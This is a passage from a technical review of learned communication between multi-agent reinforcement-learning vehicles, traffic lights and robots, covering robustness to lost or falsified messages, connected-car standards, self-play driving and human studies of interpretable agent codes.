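These cars also had a vision range of one cell, and cars that sent no messages have reached about 85 percent under such conditions. CommNet and TarMAC did worse than that without the penalty, so the penalty may have helped mainly by improving training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that concentrated messages give clearer learning signals.

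The penalty doesn't reduce the number of bits sent, because a car still transmits all the numbers in its message, including the small ones. It may also make messages more fragile. If most of a warning sits in one number, losing part of the message can erase the warning, whereas one spread over 128 numbers would only weaken.

### Falsified messages

An attacker who alters messages can do far more damage than random noise, because the changes can come at the worst moment. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied an attacker who knows the cars' networks completely and slightly changes some of the messages sent to one car at a time. They compared cars that share their raw observations with RIAL cars, which exchange short strings of symbols. The table shows collisions per episode, and its last column shows the worst result among all the attacks they tried.

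| Junction | Messages | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 5 cars | Raw observations | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| Small, up to 5 cars | Learned symbols | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Large, up to 20 cars | Raw observations | 0.14 | 22.0 |
| Large, up to 20 cars | Learned symbols | 0.16 | 0.67 |

An attack caused more collisions by targeting moments when a car's choice mattered than by targeting moments when the car was easiest to mislead. On the small junction, one attack changed the car's action every time, yet collisions stayed at 0.01 per episode. A car is easy to sway when gas and brake seem about equally good to it, but then its choice usually doesn't matter. Another attack targeted moments when the two choices had very different expected rewards, as they would for a car about to enter an occupied crossing. It changed the action in only 54 percent of the attacked steps, but collisions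 rose to 1.48 per episode.

The most damaging attacks targeted a car whose decision depended strongly on its messages, at a moment when a mistake would do serious harm. Which of that car's messages were changed mattered less. On the large junction, changing randomly chosen messages did nearly as much damage as changing the most influential ones.

Without an attack, cars that shared raw observations drove no more safely than cars with learned symbols. Sharing everything made them depend on their messages without any visible benefit. The symbols may have protected the other cars because small changes couldn't turn one symbol into another. But those cars may also have made little use of their messages, since the attacks rarely changed what they did on the large junction. A comparison with cars that sent no messages would help tell these explanations apart.

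Standen and colleagues suggest having receivers replace each incoming message with the nearest valid symbol, though they didn't test any defenses. This would cancel small changes and require no extra transmission. An attacker would then have to replace whole messages, which might be easier to notice. The cars would have to use a discrete code, which is usually harder to learn, but in these tests the two kinds of car had almost the same number of collisions without an attack.

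Research on "robust" communication often addresses a different problem. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) train messages to help predict what the agents will observe next, then compress them with some loss of information. Agents in StarCraft battles could still learn with their ten-number messages compressed, but they won less often as compression increased. The method needs an additional prediction network during training. At a junction with ten cars, it earned more reward than the methods Pina and colleagues compared it with, but that test used uncompressed messages. These results do not show whether the agents could withstand a false message.

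### Safer, or less reliant on each other

Training with lost messages could make cars safer either by teaching them a code that fails safely or by teaching them to ignore each other. The two-car example from the beginning, where a collision lowers the reward by 10 and braking lowers it by 1, shows the difference. Car A always goes, and car B decides whether to brake. Suppose a lost message looks like silence. The table gives the average reward for three ways of driving.

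| What B does at the edge | No losses | 10% lost | 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signals "I am here"; B goes if it hears nothing | −0.25 | −0.48 | −0.93 |
| A signals "all clear"; B brakes if it hears nothing | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| B always brakes | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The two codes work equally well over a perfect channel, so training favors the safe one only if some messages are lost. But if the cars have already settled on the first code, they do better to ignore messages once more than 11 percent are lost.

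Penalizing cars for sending messages has the opposite effect. The code that needs the fewest messages uses silence for the most common situation, which in light traffic is an empty road. A car trained to save bandwidth may therefore learn that silence means it can go, which is dangerous when messages get lost.

The experiments show signs of both reliance and caution. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* trained agents on the digit task with channels of different sizes. Between the unlimited channel and the smallest one, a measure of how much messages affected the receivers fell from 0.26 to 0.13, and accuracy fell from 97 to 90 percent. Agents without messages reached only 82 percent, so the agents with the smallest channel still benefited from communicating, even though they relied on each other less. The blind cars trained on the crowded channel also still relied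 on each other, since they succeeded 87 percent of the time with short messages and 30 percent with none.

A direct test at the junction would be to train one team with message loss, one with a perfect channel and one without messages, then compare all three at several loss rates. If the team trained with message loss did no better than the one without messages, it would only have learned to ignore messages.

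Relying less on messages may be the better protection against an attacker. The safe code in the example doesn't help, because an attacker can send "all clear" as easily as any other message. Cars that can see a little of the road could check such a message against their own view and brake if the two disagree, but blind cars have no way to check it.

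## Traffic lights, robots and road vehicles

Blind cars on a grid depend on messages because they have little other information. A traffic light can observe its own junction, and a real car has cameras and other sensors, so messages are worth sending only if they add to what the receiver already observes. Physical machines also have to send messages over radio links, which delay some and lose others.

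### Traffic lights that signal to their neighbors

In *Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Emergent Communication*, Gupta, Hazra and Dukkipati (2020) used traffic lights, rather than cars, as the agents. They built two road networks in the traffic simulator SUMO, one with 10 junctions and one with 28. Each light received an image of its own junction that showed only the front of the queues, and the images of neighboring junctions did not overlap. Every five seconds, the light chose one of three or four safe combinations of red and green. Every second, it also sent a short string of bits to the neighboring lights, which received it one second later.

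The reward for light i was

rᵢ = −(ℓᵢ + wᵢ + eᵢ − Σ dᵢⱼ), summed over the lanes j at its junction

where ℓ is the number of waiting vehicles, w their total waiting time, e the number of emergency stops, and d the average speed in a lane as a share of the speed limit. Because this reward covers only the light's own junction, a light gains little directly from helping its neighbors. Training supplied the incentive, because each receiver's error also trained the sender, as in DIAL. Receivers weighted their incoming messages with attention, as in TarMAC.

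The communicating lights did better than five alternatives:

- lights on a fixed timer
- lights that switched when a queue reached five vehicles
- lights that each learned independently
- IntelliLight, an earlier learning method that also received queue lengths and waiting times
- lights that sent their neighbors the quantities in the reward formula, in a fixed format

The fixed format helped, but less than the learned code. This doesn't show that a learned code beats every designed one, because the quantities in the reward formula leave out useful facts, such as which direction the neighbor will give a green light next.

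A better test of the messages was to train the same neural network with every message replaced by zeros. On the smaller road network, these lights averaged a reward of about −150, compared with −65 for the lights that communicated. Unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the difference, because the lights trained with blank messages from the start, and neither can model size, because the two neural networks were equally large.

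Gupta and colleagues also stopped one light from using its own view, so that it had to rely on its neighbors' messages. The reward fell only from −65 to −75. When they blocked a neighboring light's view as well, the reward fell to −170. If losing each view lowered the reward by 10 points regardless of the other, losing both would have lowered it by about 20 points instead of 105. The two lights therefore seem to have made up for each other's missing view. Blocking the views of two lights that were not neighbors would have tested this explanation more directly.

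### What the lights' symbols meant

To find out whether symbols related to actions, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information between each symbol m from one light and each action a by another:

log [p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))]

This is the logarithm in the mutual information formula, taken for a single pair of symbol and action. Suppose a light sends a certain symbol 10 percent of the time and its neighbor gives green to the north–south road 25 percent of the time. If the neighbor always gives that road green when the symbol arrives, the value is log(0.10 / 0.025) ≈ 1.39. If the symbol and the action are unrelated, the value is zero.

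Gupta and colleagues plotted the symbols according to these values and found separate clusters, each associated with one of the receiver's actions. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the researchers used the same values to position the symbols and to assign each one to an action. The correlation also does not prove that the receiver was following the symbol. A group of cars that passes one junction soon reaches the next, so both lights may be responding to the same traffic. The experiment with blank messages, however, shows that the symbols mattered.

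The code also reflected the shape of the network. Lights that sent messages to the same neighbor used similar sets of symbols, which makes sense because their training signals came from the same receiver. The larger network consisted of two groups of 14 junctions, joined by only two one-way lanes. Each group developed its own vocabulary, with some overlap, even though the lights weren't told which group they belonged to.

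The lights performed poorly when the network changed. When the researchers blocked a random road, the reward fell to about −177. Lights trained on 25 variants of the network scored about −55 in the same test, better than the original lights scored with every road open.

Engineers can also choose what traffic lights share. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), nine lights on a 3 by 3 grid share one learned policy. Each light receives its own current phase, the time since that phase last changed, and whether the junction is clearing between phases, along with the same information about its four neighbors. This information supplies what was missing from the fixed format that Gupta and colleagues tested, and engineers can read it directly. Both studies used simulated traffic, so neither shows how its system would perform on real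 streets.

### Five robots and a narrow gap

In early simulations of communicating robots, messages usually arrived instantly. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019) lists this assumption among its limitations. A robot in that study needed about 2 milliseconds to compute its next move, so on a real team, sending a message by radio could easily take longer than the computation.

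Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, tested learned communication with messages sent between physical robots. Their policy was a graph neural network (GNN), in which each robot combines messages from the robots within range. Five wheeled robots had to pass through a narrow gap in a wall and take up new positions on the other side. Each robot had its own position and goal but could not see the others. It broadcast an encoded version of this information to robots within 2 meters. The robots had learned what to send and how to respond through reinforcement learning in simulation.

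The researchers moved the system from simulation to independent robots in stages. They ran 192 trials at each stage, using 16 sets of start and goal positions. A trial succeeded if every robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Robots | Where the policy ran | How messages traveled | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | One computer, all robots in step | Instantly | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
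| Real | One computer, all robots in step | Inside the computer | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| Real | One computer, each robot at its own pace | Inside the computer | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
| Real | On each robot | Through a Wi-Fi router | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
| Real | On each robot | Directly between robots | 70.3% | 9.9 s |

The total drop from simulation to robots that communicated directly was 25.5 percentage points. Real motors and wheels account for 5.7 points, and letting the robots act at slightly different times accounts for another 4.2. The remaining 15.6 points came with the move to onboard computers and radio. That move doesn't explain most of the lost time, since the robots were already almost 3 seconds slower before they used radio messages.

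With the communication software's default settings and 200 messages per second, only 44 percent of messages arrived. Blumenkamp and colleagues then broadcast each message once, instead of sending a separate copy to every robot, and limited retries. With these changes, about 84 percent of messages arrived within 20 milliseconds, and the rest were lost. If losses are independent, a robot with four others in range receives all four messages about half the time.

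When the researchers added communication delays to the simulation, the success rate fell sharply, while the time to finish changed much less. This suggests that late messages cause collisions because robots respond to where their teammates used to be. Extending the communication range to the whole team did not help. The success rate was 66.7 percent instead of 70.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra messages put the robots in an unfamiliar situation, because in training they had never received messages from the whole team while passing through the gap.

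Lost messages would probably affect a car less, because it can see many of the vehicles around it. But a car might not have an external system like the one that tracked these robots' positions and sent them over a separate network, even in the trials where the robots made all their own decisions.

### What connected cars send

Cars with radios already exchange messages, but engineers designed the message formats. The main one in North America is the basic safety message of SAE International, a standards body. It contains the car's position, speed, heading, acceleration, brake status and size, and is normally sent ten times a second. The European standards body ETSI has a similar cooperative awareness message, sent one to ten times a second. ETSI has also worked on maneuver coordination messages, which let vehicles share their planned paths and ask each other for room. A car could use a maneuver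 message to announce that it is about to brake for a vehicle that others cannot see, whereas an awareness message would show this only once the car had begun to slow down.

When messages have agreed meanings, cars from different makers can understand each other the first time they meet, which separately trained teams usually cannot do. A regulator can also check a reported speed of 50 km/h against the car's actual speed, but has no such test for a list of 64 learned numbers. And each maker can retrain its driving software without forcing the others to retrain theirs.

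Deployment of car-to-car radio has been slow. Volkswagen made it standard in Europe on the Golf it launched in 2019. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed in 2016 to require these radios in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. Disagreement over which radio technology to use also caused delays, and the Federal Communications Commission did not settle its rules for the newer, cellular-based system until 2024.

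An early buyer gets little benefit, because two cars can warn each other only if both have a compatible radio. If 10 percent of cars have one, both cars will be equipped in 1 percent of random encounters. If 50 percent have one, that rises to 25 percent.

### Sharing what the sensors detect

A car with a radio can help more often if it also reports other road users, including those without a radio. It can send its raw sensor data, a learned summary of the data, or a list of the objects it has detected. Raw data needs more bandwidth than most radio links have, so in practice the choice is between learned summaries, whose numbers have no agreed meaning, and object lists, which engineers can read.

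In *COOPERNAUT*, Cui, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars to send learned summaries of their LiDAR data. LiDAR sensors measure distances with laser light and produce a cloud of points. A network reduces 65,536 points to 128 key points, each with three coordinates and 128 learned features. The receiving car shifts these points to match its own position, combines them with its own view, and computes how much to steer, accelerate and brake.

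The cars learned by imitating an expert program that could see the whole scene, not from reward. But as in CommNet, the receiver's error trained the sender's messages, so they came to contain what the receiver needed to drive like the expert.

Cui and colleagues tested the system in three situations where a large vehicle or a line of traffic hides another car. The car had to overtake a truck that blocked its view of oncoming traffic, turn left across lanes hidden by a truck, or enter a junction while a hidden car ran a red light. The hidden car had no radio, so only a third vehicle could report it. Sharing information improved the average success rate by 40 percent compared with using only the car's own sensors.

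The receiving car used messages from at most three nearby vehicles, chosen at random. If six were sharing and only one could see the hidden car, its warning would get through half the time. Attention like TarMAC's could pick out the relevant message, but only after all six had arrived, and the radio link already has little spare capacity. At 32 bits per number, one message is about 540,000 bits. The best vehicle radio that Cui and colleagues measured carried 7.2 million bits per second, so each message would take about 75 milliseconds to send.

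Researchers at Toyota chose to have cars share lists of detected objects in a test with real cars. In *CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each car sends the position, size, direction, speed and type of every object it detects. The receiving car adds these objects to its own list and plans as usual, giving less weight to reports that are old, uncertain or from a less trusted source. Engineers wrote these rules, whereas TarMAC's cars learned how much weight to give each message.

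At a real junction where the view was blocked, a car turning left and using only its own sensors detected a vehicle coming from the left only as it was entering the area where they could collide. When another car sent reports, these alerted it to the vehicle from the start, and it stopped early. The system used only 90,000 bits per second. At that rate, a single COOPERNAUT message would take about six seconds to send. The delay averaged 89 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.2 meters.

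Sharing object lists benefits carmakers because each car keeps its own detection and planning software. COOPERNAUT's cars can read each other's features only because they all use the same encoder. However, learned features can preserve hints that a detector would discard, such as a few points from a partly hidden bicycle. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that sharing features gives more accurate detection than sharing object lists, but note that few systems of either kind have been tested on real vehicles. Their own test used prototype radios, another sign that deployment is still at an early stage in 2026.

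### Coordinating without a channel

Cars may not need messages if they learn to drive well enough. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues make the best case for this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They trained simulated road users through self-play, with a copy of the same policy controlling each agent. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometers. The cars observed the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not where those vehicles were going or how cautiously they drove, and they had no channel for sharing that information.

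The trained cars merged from several blocked highway lanes into one and combined three streams of traffic without traffic lights. Early in training, only the cars with the easiest route got through, but by the end all of them reliably got through. In long simulations with every car set to drive safely, they averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents.

Road vehicles can communicate through motion. A car that slows down before a merge shows the others that it is giving way, and they can respond a fraction of a second later. Cars in the traffic junction task have fewer ways to do this, because they can only move one cell or stop, and blind cars cannot see each other move or stop.

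In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) had already found that cars can develop conventions without communicating. They rewarded simulated cars for reaching their destinations quickly without crashing. The cars learned to keep to lanes and maintain a safe distance, and at a junction copied from a real one, the first car to arrive was also the first to leave about 85 percent of the time. The cars also learned to use traffic lights whose states had no preset meaning, so the researchers had to watch the trained cars to find out which state meant "stop".

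These conventions were stronger when the cars' sensors were less reliable. Cars kept to their lanes more consistently when a quarter or half of their distance measurements were missing, though training worked poorly when three quarters were missing. Predictable positions are more useful to a car that can't detect the others reliably.

Pal and colleagues also gave cars a one-bit signal that only the car behind could receive. As the sensors got worse, the signal became more closely related to the sender's direction. Pal and colleagues conclude that the cars relied more on communication, but this measure doesn't show whether the cars behind used the signal.

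Silent conventions have the same weakness as private codes, because they work best among cars that trained together. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and set up 63 encounters in which two cars would collide if neither changed speed. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, the opposite of the legal rule. Hiding the lines that mark who must yield changed the outcome only once.

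Sisask and colleagues had not rewarded cars for obeying these lines, so disobeying them was not a failure to learn the task. It would still be dangerous on a real road, where a driver on the side road expects the other car to keep going. In tests alongside cars controlled by other software, a car using their policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both cars stopped, and neither made room for the other.

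A little human data can bring these conventions closer to those on real roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) penalized cars during training for departing from a policy that imitated human drivers. With 30 minutes of recorded driving, the trained car's at-fault collision rate among replayed human traffic fell from 2.1 to 0.7 percent. Cars can thus become more compatible with others without exchanging messages, though the recorded drivers could not react to the trained car.

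### When a channel still helps

Many cars trained by self-play have had better information than real cars. According to *Pictura* (2026), earlier large-scale demonstrations gave cars the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles, even those hidden from view. A simulator that supplies a hidden car's position provides the same information as a perfect communication channel. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did include some noise and missing information, but acknowledge that they largely left out perception. Sisask and colleagues assumed perfect detection and name hidden objects as a problem to solve before their cars can drive in Tartu.

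*Pictura* also shows that self-play can work without this advantage. Its cars learned from simulated camera views over about 35 million kilometers. They drove nearly as well as cars with exact information, and better on road layouts from real recordings. This strengthens the case against a communication channel in ordinary traffic, where a car can see most of what matters.

Safety rules don't remove the problem of hidden cars either. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, combined reinforcement learning with control barrier functions, which restrict a car to actions that keep it safe. In the simplest form, b is the distance between two cars minus the minimum safe distance, and the rule is

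rate of change of b ≥ −α · b

If α is 0.5 per second, two cars with 10 meters to spare may approach each other at no more than 5 meters per second. With 2 meters to spare, the limit is 1 meter per second. The limit shrinks with the margin, so the margin never falls below zero. Simulated cars using this method crossed conflicting roads safely at least 95 percent of the time. But the rule applies only to vehicles that a car can observe, and Ahmad and colleagues assume there is still a safe margin when a vehicle first comes into view. A car that emerges from behind a truck may already be too close.

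A rough calculation shows how much a message can help in such a case. A car that brakes at 4 meters per second squared needs v²/(2 · 4) meters to stop from speed v, which is 24 meters at 50 km/h. If a truck hides crossing traffic until the car is 15 meters away, the car can't stop in time, however well it has learned to drive. Without messages, it would have to slow to about 39 km/h or less every time its view is blocked. A warning one second earlier would give it another 14 meters, enough to stop, so it could keep its speed whenever the road was clear.

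The car would still have to slow down if it received no message, because the hidden car may have no radio and there may be no other car with a view of the road.

Vehicles can also use a channel to share intentions that their motion doesn't yet reveal, such as which exit a driver plans to take. Turn signals already do this, and everyone knows what they mean. Two cars that have stopped face to face could decide which one should back up by exchanging a single bit, if both interpret it the same way.

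In all these cases, a fixed format can carry the necessary information. A learned code would have to outperform it within the same bandwidth, for instance by preserving the faint outline of a cyclist that an object list would omit. Testing this would require comparing cars that share object lists with cars that share learned features, using the same sensors and radio limit, at junctions where the hidden road user is hard to detect.

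## A human driver among learned agents

Even if carmakers agree on a message format, a person driving among their cars has to understand the messages. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) gave a person control of one car at the traffic junction while 5 to 9 cars controlled by trained agents were already on the road. Neither the person nor the agents could see the other cars. The agents had developed their communication code by practicing with each other, without any human data.

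### Why machine codes are hard for people

Most of the cars described so far send lists of numbers. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, call such a code "neuralese" and show why it is hard to interpret, using the example of two cars that must cross the same intersection without seeing each other. The cars might report their exact coordinates at every step, or they might only announce when they enter and leave the intersection. An observer could tell at once which strategy they had learned if they used English, but not from their actual messages, which were lists of 64 numbers.

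The volume of messages is another obstacle. Nine cars that each send one message per step produce 360 messages in 40 steps. CommNet can average them, but a person has to notice the few that matter. Karten and colleagues cite research showing that people miss more of the important messages as the number of irrelevant ones grows. They also cite an analysis of many studies of human teams, in which the quality of communication was more closely related to performance than its frequency.

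Agents that learn without people may also divide up the world in unfamiliar ways, as the symbols in the photograph game did. Their behavior may be unfamiliar too. Karten and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people watched trained agents play Ms. Pac-Man or a very simple strategy game. Even with graphics that explained the agents' choices, the viewers predicted the next action no better than chance.

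### Translating a finished code

Andreas and colleagues tried to translate neuralese into English. Their method treats two messages as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same belief about the sender. For a message z and a listener's own view x_b, this belief is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

which gives the probability of each situation x_a that the sender might be in. The method compares beliefs using the KL divergence, the measure that I2C uses to decide whether a message matters, and picks the English phrase with the lowest average divergence.

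Suppose a list of numbers implies an 80 percent chance that the sender is at the edge of the crossing, while the phrase "at the crossing" implies 70 percent and "all clear" implies 10 percent. The divergence is 0.03 for "at the crossing" and 1.36 for "all clear", so the method picks "at the crossing".

To find out what people say in each situation, the researchers recorded almost 400 games in which pairs of people drove the two cars and messaged each other in English. They then tested whether a listener could tell from a message which of two situations the sender had been in. Agents listening to their own code were right 85 percent of the time. A simulated human listener given translations was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

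The translations did not help the cars much either. The researchers replayed a person's recorded driving and messages alongside a trained agent that received translations of those messages. The pair completed 67 percent of games, compared with 64 percent when the translations were random. The recording could not react to the agent, so this did not test real cooperation.

*Learning Translations* (2024) had some success with messages that told a person what to do. A player had to steer toward one of eight goals, and only an artificial partner knew which one. The partner had developed a private code with other agents, then learned to translate it into the instructions "accelerate", "turn clockwise" and "turn anti-clockwise" from 70 recorded games in which one person steered both vehicles. Its instructions helped the player reach the goal, while those of an agent that had only imitated the recordings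 were no more useful than random ones. The players were the researchers themselves, but they didn't know which partner they had.

The player in that game only had to follow instructions. Andreas and colleagues aimed for translations that give people accurate beliefs, because a translator designed only to produce the right action may have to output a false statement.

### Tokens with neighbors

Karten and colleagues instead trained agents to use a code that people might find easier to learn. They used a method from *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021), in which agents choose from a limited set of tokens called prototypes. Each prototype is a short list of numbers that the agents adjust during training.

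Discrete messages are usually one-hot vectors, which are lists with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the distance between two messages doesn't reflect how similar their meanings are. The invented example below gives three meanings in both forms.

| Meaning | One-hot vector | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| North road, near the crossing | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.8) |
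| North road, farther back | (0, 1, 0) | (0.9, 0.6) |
| South road, near the crossing | (0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.3) |

Any two one-hot vectors are 1.41 apart. The two prototypes for the north road are only 0.2 apart, and both are at least 0.85 from the prototype for the south road.

To send a prototype, the agent's network first computes a probability for each token from the observation o:

π = f(o)

d = one-hot vector for the token with the highest value of g + log π

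t = d × T

Here g is random noise, and T is a table with one prototype in each row. Multiplying T by d selects one row, so the agent always sends one of a fixed set of messages. For the learning step, the method replaces this discrete choice with a smooth approximation so that backpropagation can adjust both the network and the table.

Tucker and colleagues tested the idea with a speaker that directed a listener to one of nine landmarks, arranged in three groups of three. Prototypes and one-hot vectors worked equally well over a perfect channel, but prototypes did better over a noisy one. The agents had given similar prototypes to landmarks in the same group, so a misread message usually sent the listener somewhere close to the target.

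The researchers also tested whether people could interpret an unfamiliar token. Agents learned tokens for ten kinds of picture, six of animals and four of vehicles. The researchers plotted eight of the tokens with English labels and a ninth without one, then asked people which of two pictures the unlabeled token meant. People chose correctly 70 percent of the time. But one picture always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so people only needed to see which group the token was closer to. The reward also strongly encouraged agents to separate these groups, because they earned nothing for confusing an animal with a vehicle but still earned 0.75 for confusing two animals.

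### Holding messages to a budget

Prototypes make messages discrete but don't reduce their number. To reduce it, Karten and colleagues added a learned gate and a training method called the Enforcer. The Enforcer keeps each car close to a budget b, the share of steps in which it should send a message.

At first the gate stays open, so the cars can develop a code. Once they succeed often enough, they start controlling the gate themselves and earn a bonus for sending messages, which prevents them from suddenly falling silent. When they reach the required success rate again, the Enforcer starts to penalize any departure from the budget. If c is the share of steps in which a car actually sends a message, the main part of the penalty is

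(b − c)/b if the car sends too few messages

(c − b)/(1 − b) if it sends too many

The published formula has the opposite sign in the second case, presumably a misprint, since it would reward cars for exceeding the budget. With a budget of 0.3, a car that sends messages 60 percent of the time has a penalty of 0.43. A car that never sends a message and a car that always sends one both have a penalty of 1. Under a fixed penalty per message, by contrast, a silent car would have no penalty. Two smaller terms depend on how quickly the penalty is changing and how much of it has built up.

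The table gives success rates for teams of blind cars on the medium junction, averaged over three training runs.

| Messages | Success |
|---|---|
| Continuous, sent at every step | 99.7% |
| Prototypes, sent at every step | 95.9% |
| Continuous, learned gate | 92.6% |
| Prototypes, learned gate | 92.0% |
| Prototypes, 50% budget (sent 45% of the time) | 94.7% |
| Prototypes, 30% budget (sent 26% of the time) | 93.1% |

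Cars with the 30 percent budget did about as well as those with an ordinary learned gate, and training took about a quarter less time. Karten and colleagues describe the overall loss as small or nonexistent. But the share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.3 percent with constant continuous messages to 6.9 percent, and more than half of that increase came from switching to prototypes.

The Enforcer's penalty also worked only within narrow ranges of its settings, and outside them the cars did not keep to the budget at all. In follow-up work, Karten and colleagues wrote that penalizing messages through the reward is not an adequate way to choose a budget. Even with their later method, which drops useless messages after training, cars using discrete messages on the medium junction had to communicate about 52 percent of the time on average to avoid any loss.

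### What the tokens encoded

Before involving people, the researchers recorded where each car was when it sent each token. A token usually stood for several places on the road. Cars tended to announce their entry to the grid and afterward sent informative messages only at a few key points. They also had a token that carried no information, and used it so often that at least 30 percent of all messages could be dropped.

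Cars sent the same token whether they were about to drive or brake. The other agents could manage without this information because they remembered earlier messages and followed the same driving policy as the sender. A human driver does not know that policy and would need the information, which even a perfect translation of the tokens would leave out.

The code was easier to interpret in a simpler task, where a parent searched a 9-by-9 grid for a lost child. The child agent used nine tokens, each for a different patch of the grid, and similar tokens meant nearby patches. The distance between two tokens explained about half of the variation in the distance between the places they stood for. For the junction, Karten and colleagues report how steeply one distance rose with the other, which does not show how reliable the relationship was.

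### Learning the tokens for a lost child

Karten and colleagues used the parent-and-child task to test whether people could learn the code. They recruited 106 people online and excluded 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 76 played 20 games as the parent and 20 as the child, always with an agent in the other role. A game ended when the parent found the child or after 20 steps.

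Participants saw a panel of numbered tokens with no explanation of their meaning. As the child, a participant chose one token to send and then watched a replay of the agent's search. As the parent, the participant saw which token the agent had sent and had to search for the agent.

For half of the participants, the panel arranged prototypes by similarity, so tokens close together usually meant nearby places. The other half used one-hot tokens, which the researchers placed at random in the same layout. The table shows the average number of steps until the game ended. The figures for the parent role follow from the other two rows.

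| Participant's role | Prototypes | One-hot tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Child (sending) | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| Parent (receiving) | 12.4 | 12.7 |

The overall difference was statistically significant (F(1, 74) = 5.95, p = 0.017), and the difference for senders was large compared with the variation between people (t = 3.43, p = 0.001, Cohen's d = 0.83). Prototypes did not significantly improve results in the parent role. Karten and colleagues suggest that people keep exploring when a message is misleading, whereas the agent keeps following it. The benefit appeared when people sent messages, but a driver at a junction mainly has to understand them.

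The evidence that people learned the code over time is weaker. Their teams did not clearly take fewer steps in later games, but people decided faster. Among senders, the correlation between game number and reaction time was −0.24 with prototypes and −0.08 with one-hot tokens. Both groups had the same amount of practice, so the difference suggests that prototypes became easier to choose, beyond the speedup people get from repeating almost any task. However, practice accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in reaction times with prototypes.

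The layout may explain much of the advantage. A panel on which neighboring buttons mean neighboring places works like a rough map, even if the map is turned around, and the comparison group's panel was scrambled. An ordinary keypad with a button for each part of the grid would probably have been even easier to use. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the structure of a learned code, but it doesn't show that such a code suits them better than one an engineer could design.

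### Driving by warning triangles

At the junction, a program that Karten and colleagues call a ghost agent translated incoming messages for the participants and sent messages on their behalf, so they never saw a token. Since one token could refer to several places, the program calculated how likely each cell was to contain another car and marked possible locations with black warning triangles. Participants saw these triangles and their own route, and only had to choose between gas and brake.

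The researchers recruited 142 people and excluded 16 who did not finish. The remaining 126 each drove in 20 trials of 40 steps. The researchers assigned each person to one of three groups, whose agents had trained with different message budgets. A trial succeeded if the person's car reached its destination without a collision.

| Agents' messages | Success | Average progress | Average reaction time |
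|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s |
| 50% budget | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s |
| 30% budget | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s |

People who received fewer messages succeeded about one more time in 20 trials. This difference was significant in a chi-squared test, which checks whether success rates differ by more than chance would explain (χ² = 7.28, p = 0.026). The differences in progress (p = 0.005) and reaction time (p = 0.001) were also significant.

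These tests treat all 2,408 trials as independent, although each person contributed about 19 of them and some people are better drivers than others. A common correction divides χ² by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between trials by the same person. With a correlation of only 0.05, χ² would fall to 3.8 and p would rise to about 0.15. The true correlation could be smaller or larger, but the result is clearly more fragile than the published p-value suggests. The test of prototypes in the lost-child task avoids this problem because it compares 76 people, not their separate games.

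The experiment also has no group that drove without triangles, so it cannot show how much the messages helped. A person might avoid many collisions without messages, as the silent blind cars did when Ding and colleagues tested them in light traffic.

Even with the triangles, people drove much less safely than agents. If about eight agents share the road and each failed episode involves one crash between two of them, a collision rate of 6.9 percent means a given agent crashes in about 2 percent of episodes. People failed in 20 to 25 percent of trials. Heavier traffic when the person's car entered may explain some of this gap, and some failures may have been late arrivals rather than crashes. But people also lacked the agents' experience of how the other cars drive.

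### Fewer messages and mental effort

Karten and colleagues conclude that the right message frequency reduces mental workload and thereby improves driving. Their only measure of workload was reaction time, which was shortest with the 50 percent budget. They suggest that constant messages overloaded people and that very infrequent ones were hard to remember.

Workload cannot explain all of the improvement in driving, however. With the 30 percent budget, people succeeded more often than with constant messages but took slightly longer to react. Reaction time is also an ambiguous measure, since a driver may react quickly because the situation is clear or because they have stopped thinking about the display. A questionnaire about effort, or a second task while driving, would have helped to tell these apart.

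The three groups also drove among different agents, each with its own code. The agents that sent messages constantly often sent the uninformative token. If the ghost agent turned these messages into triangles spread over many cells, the people driving with them would have seen a more cluttered and less accurate map. Sending fewer messages would then have helped by improving the display, and hiding the uninformative triangles might have worked as well.

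The junction experiment is therefore best understood as a test of a warning display. The researchers showed people the meaning of the messages in order to study message frequency without first teaching them the code. Only the lost-child task tested whether people could learn the tokens.

### Few trials with people since then

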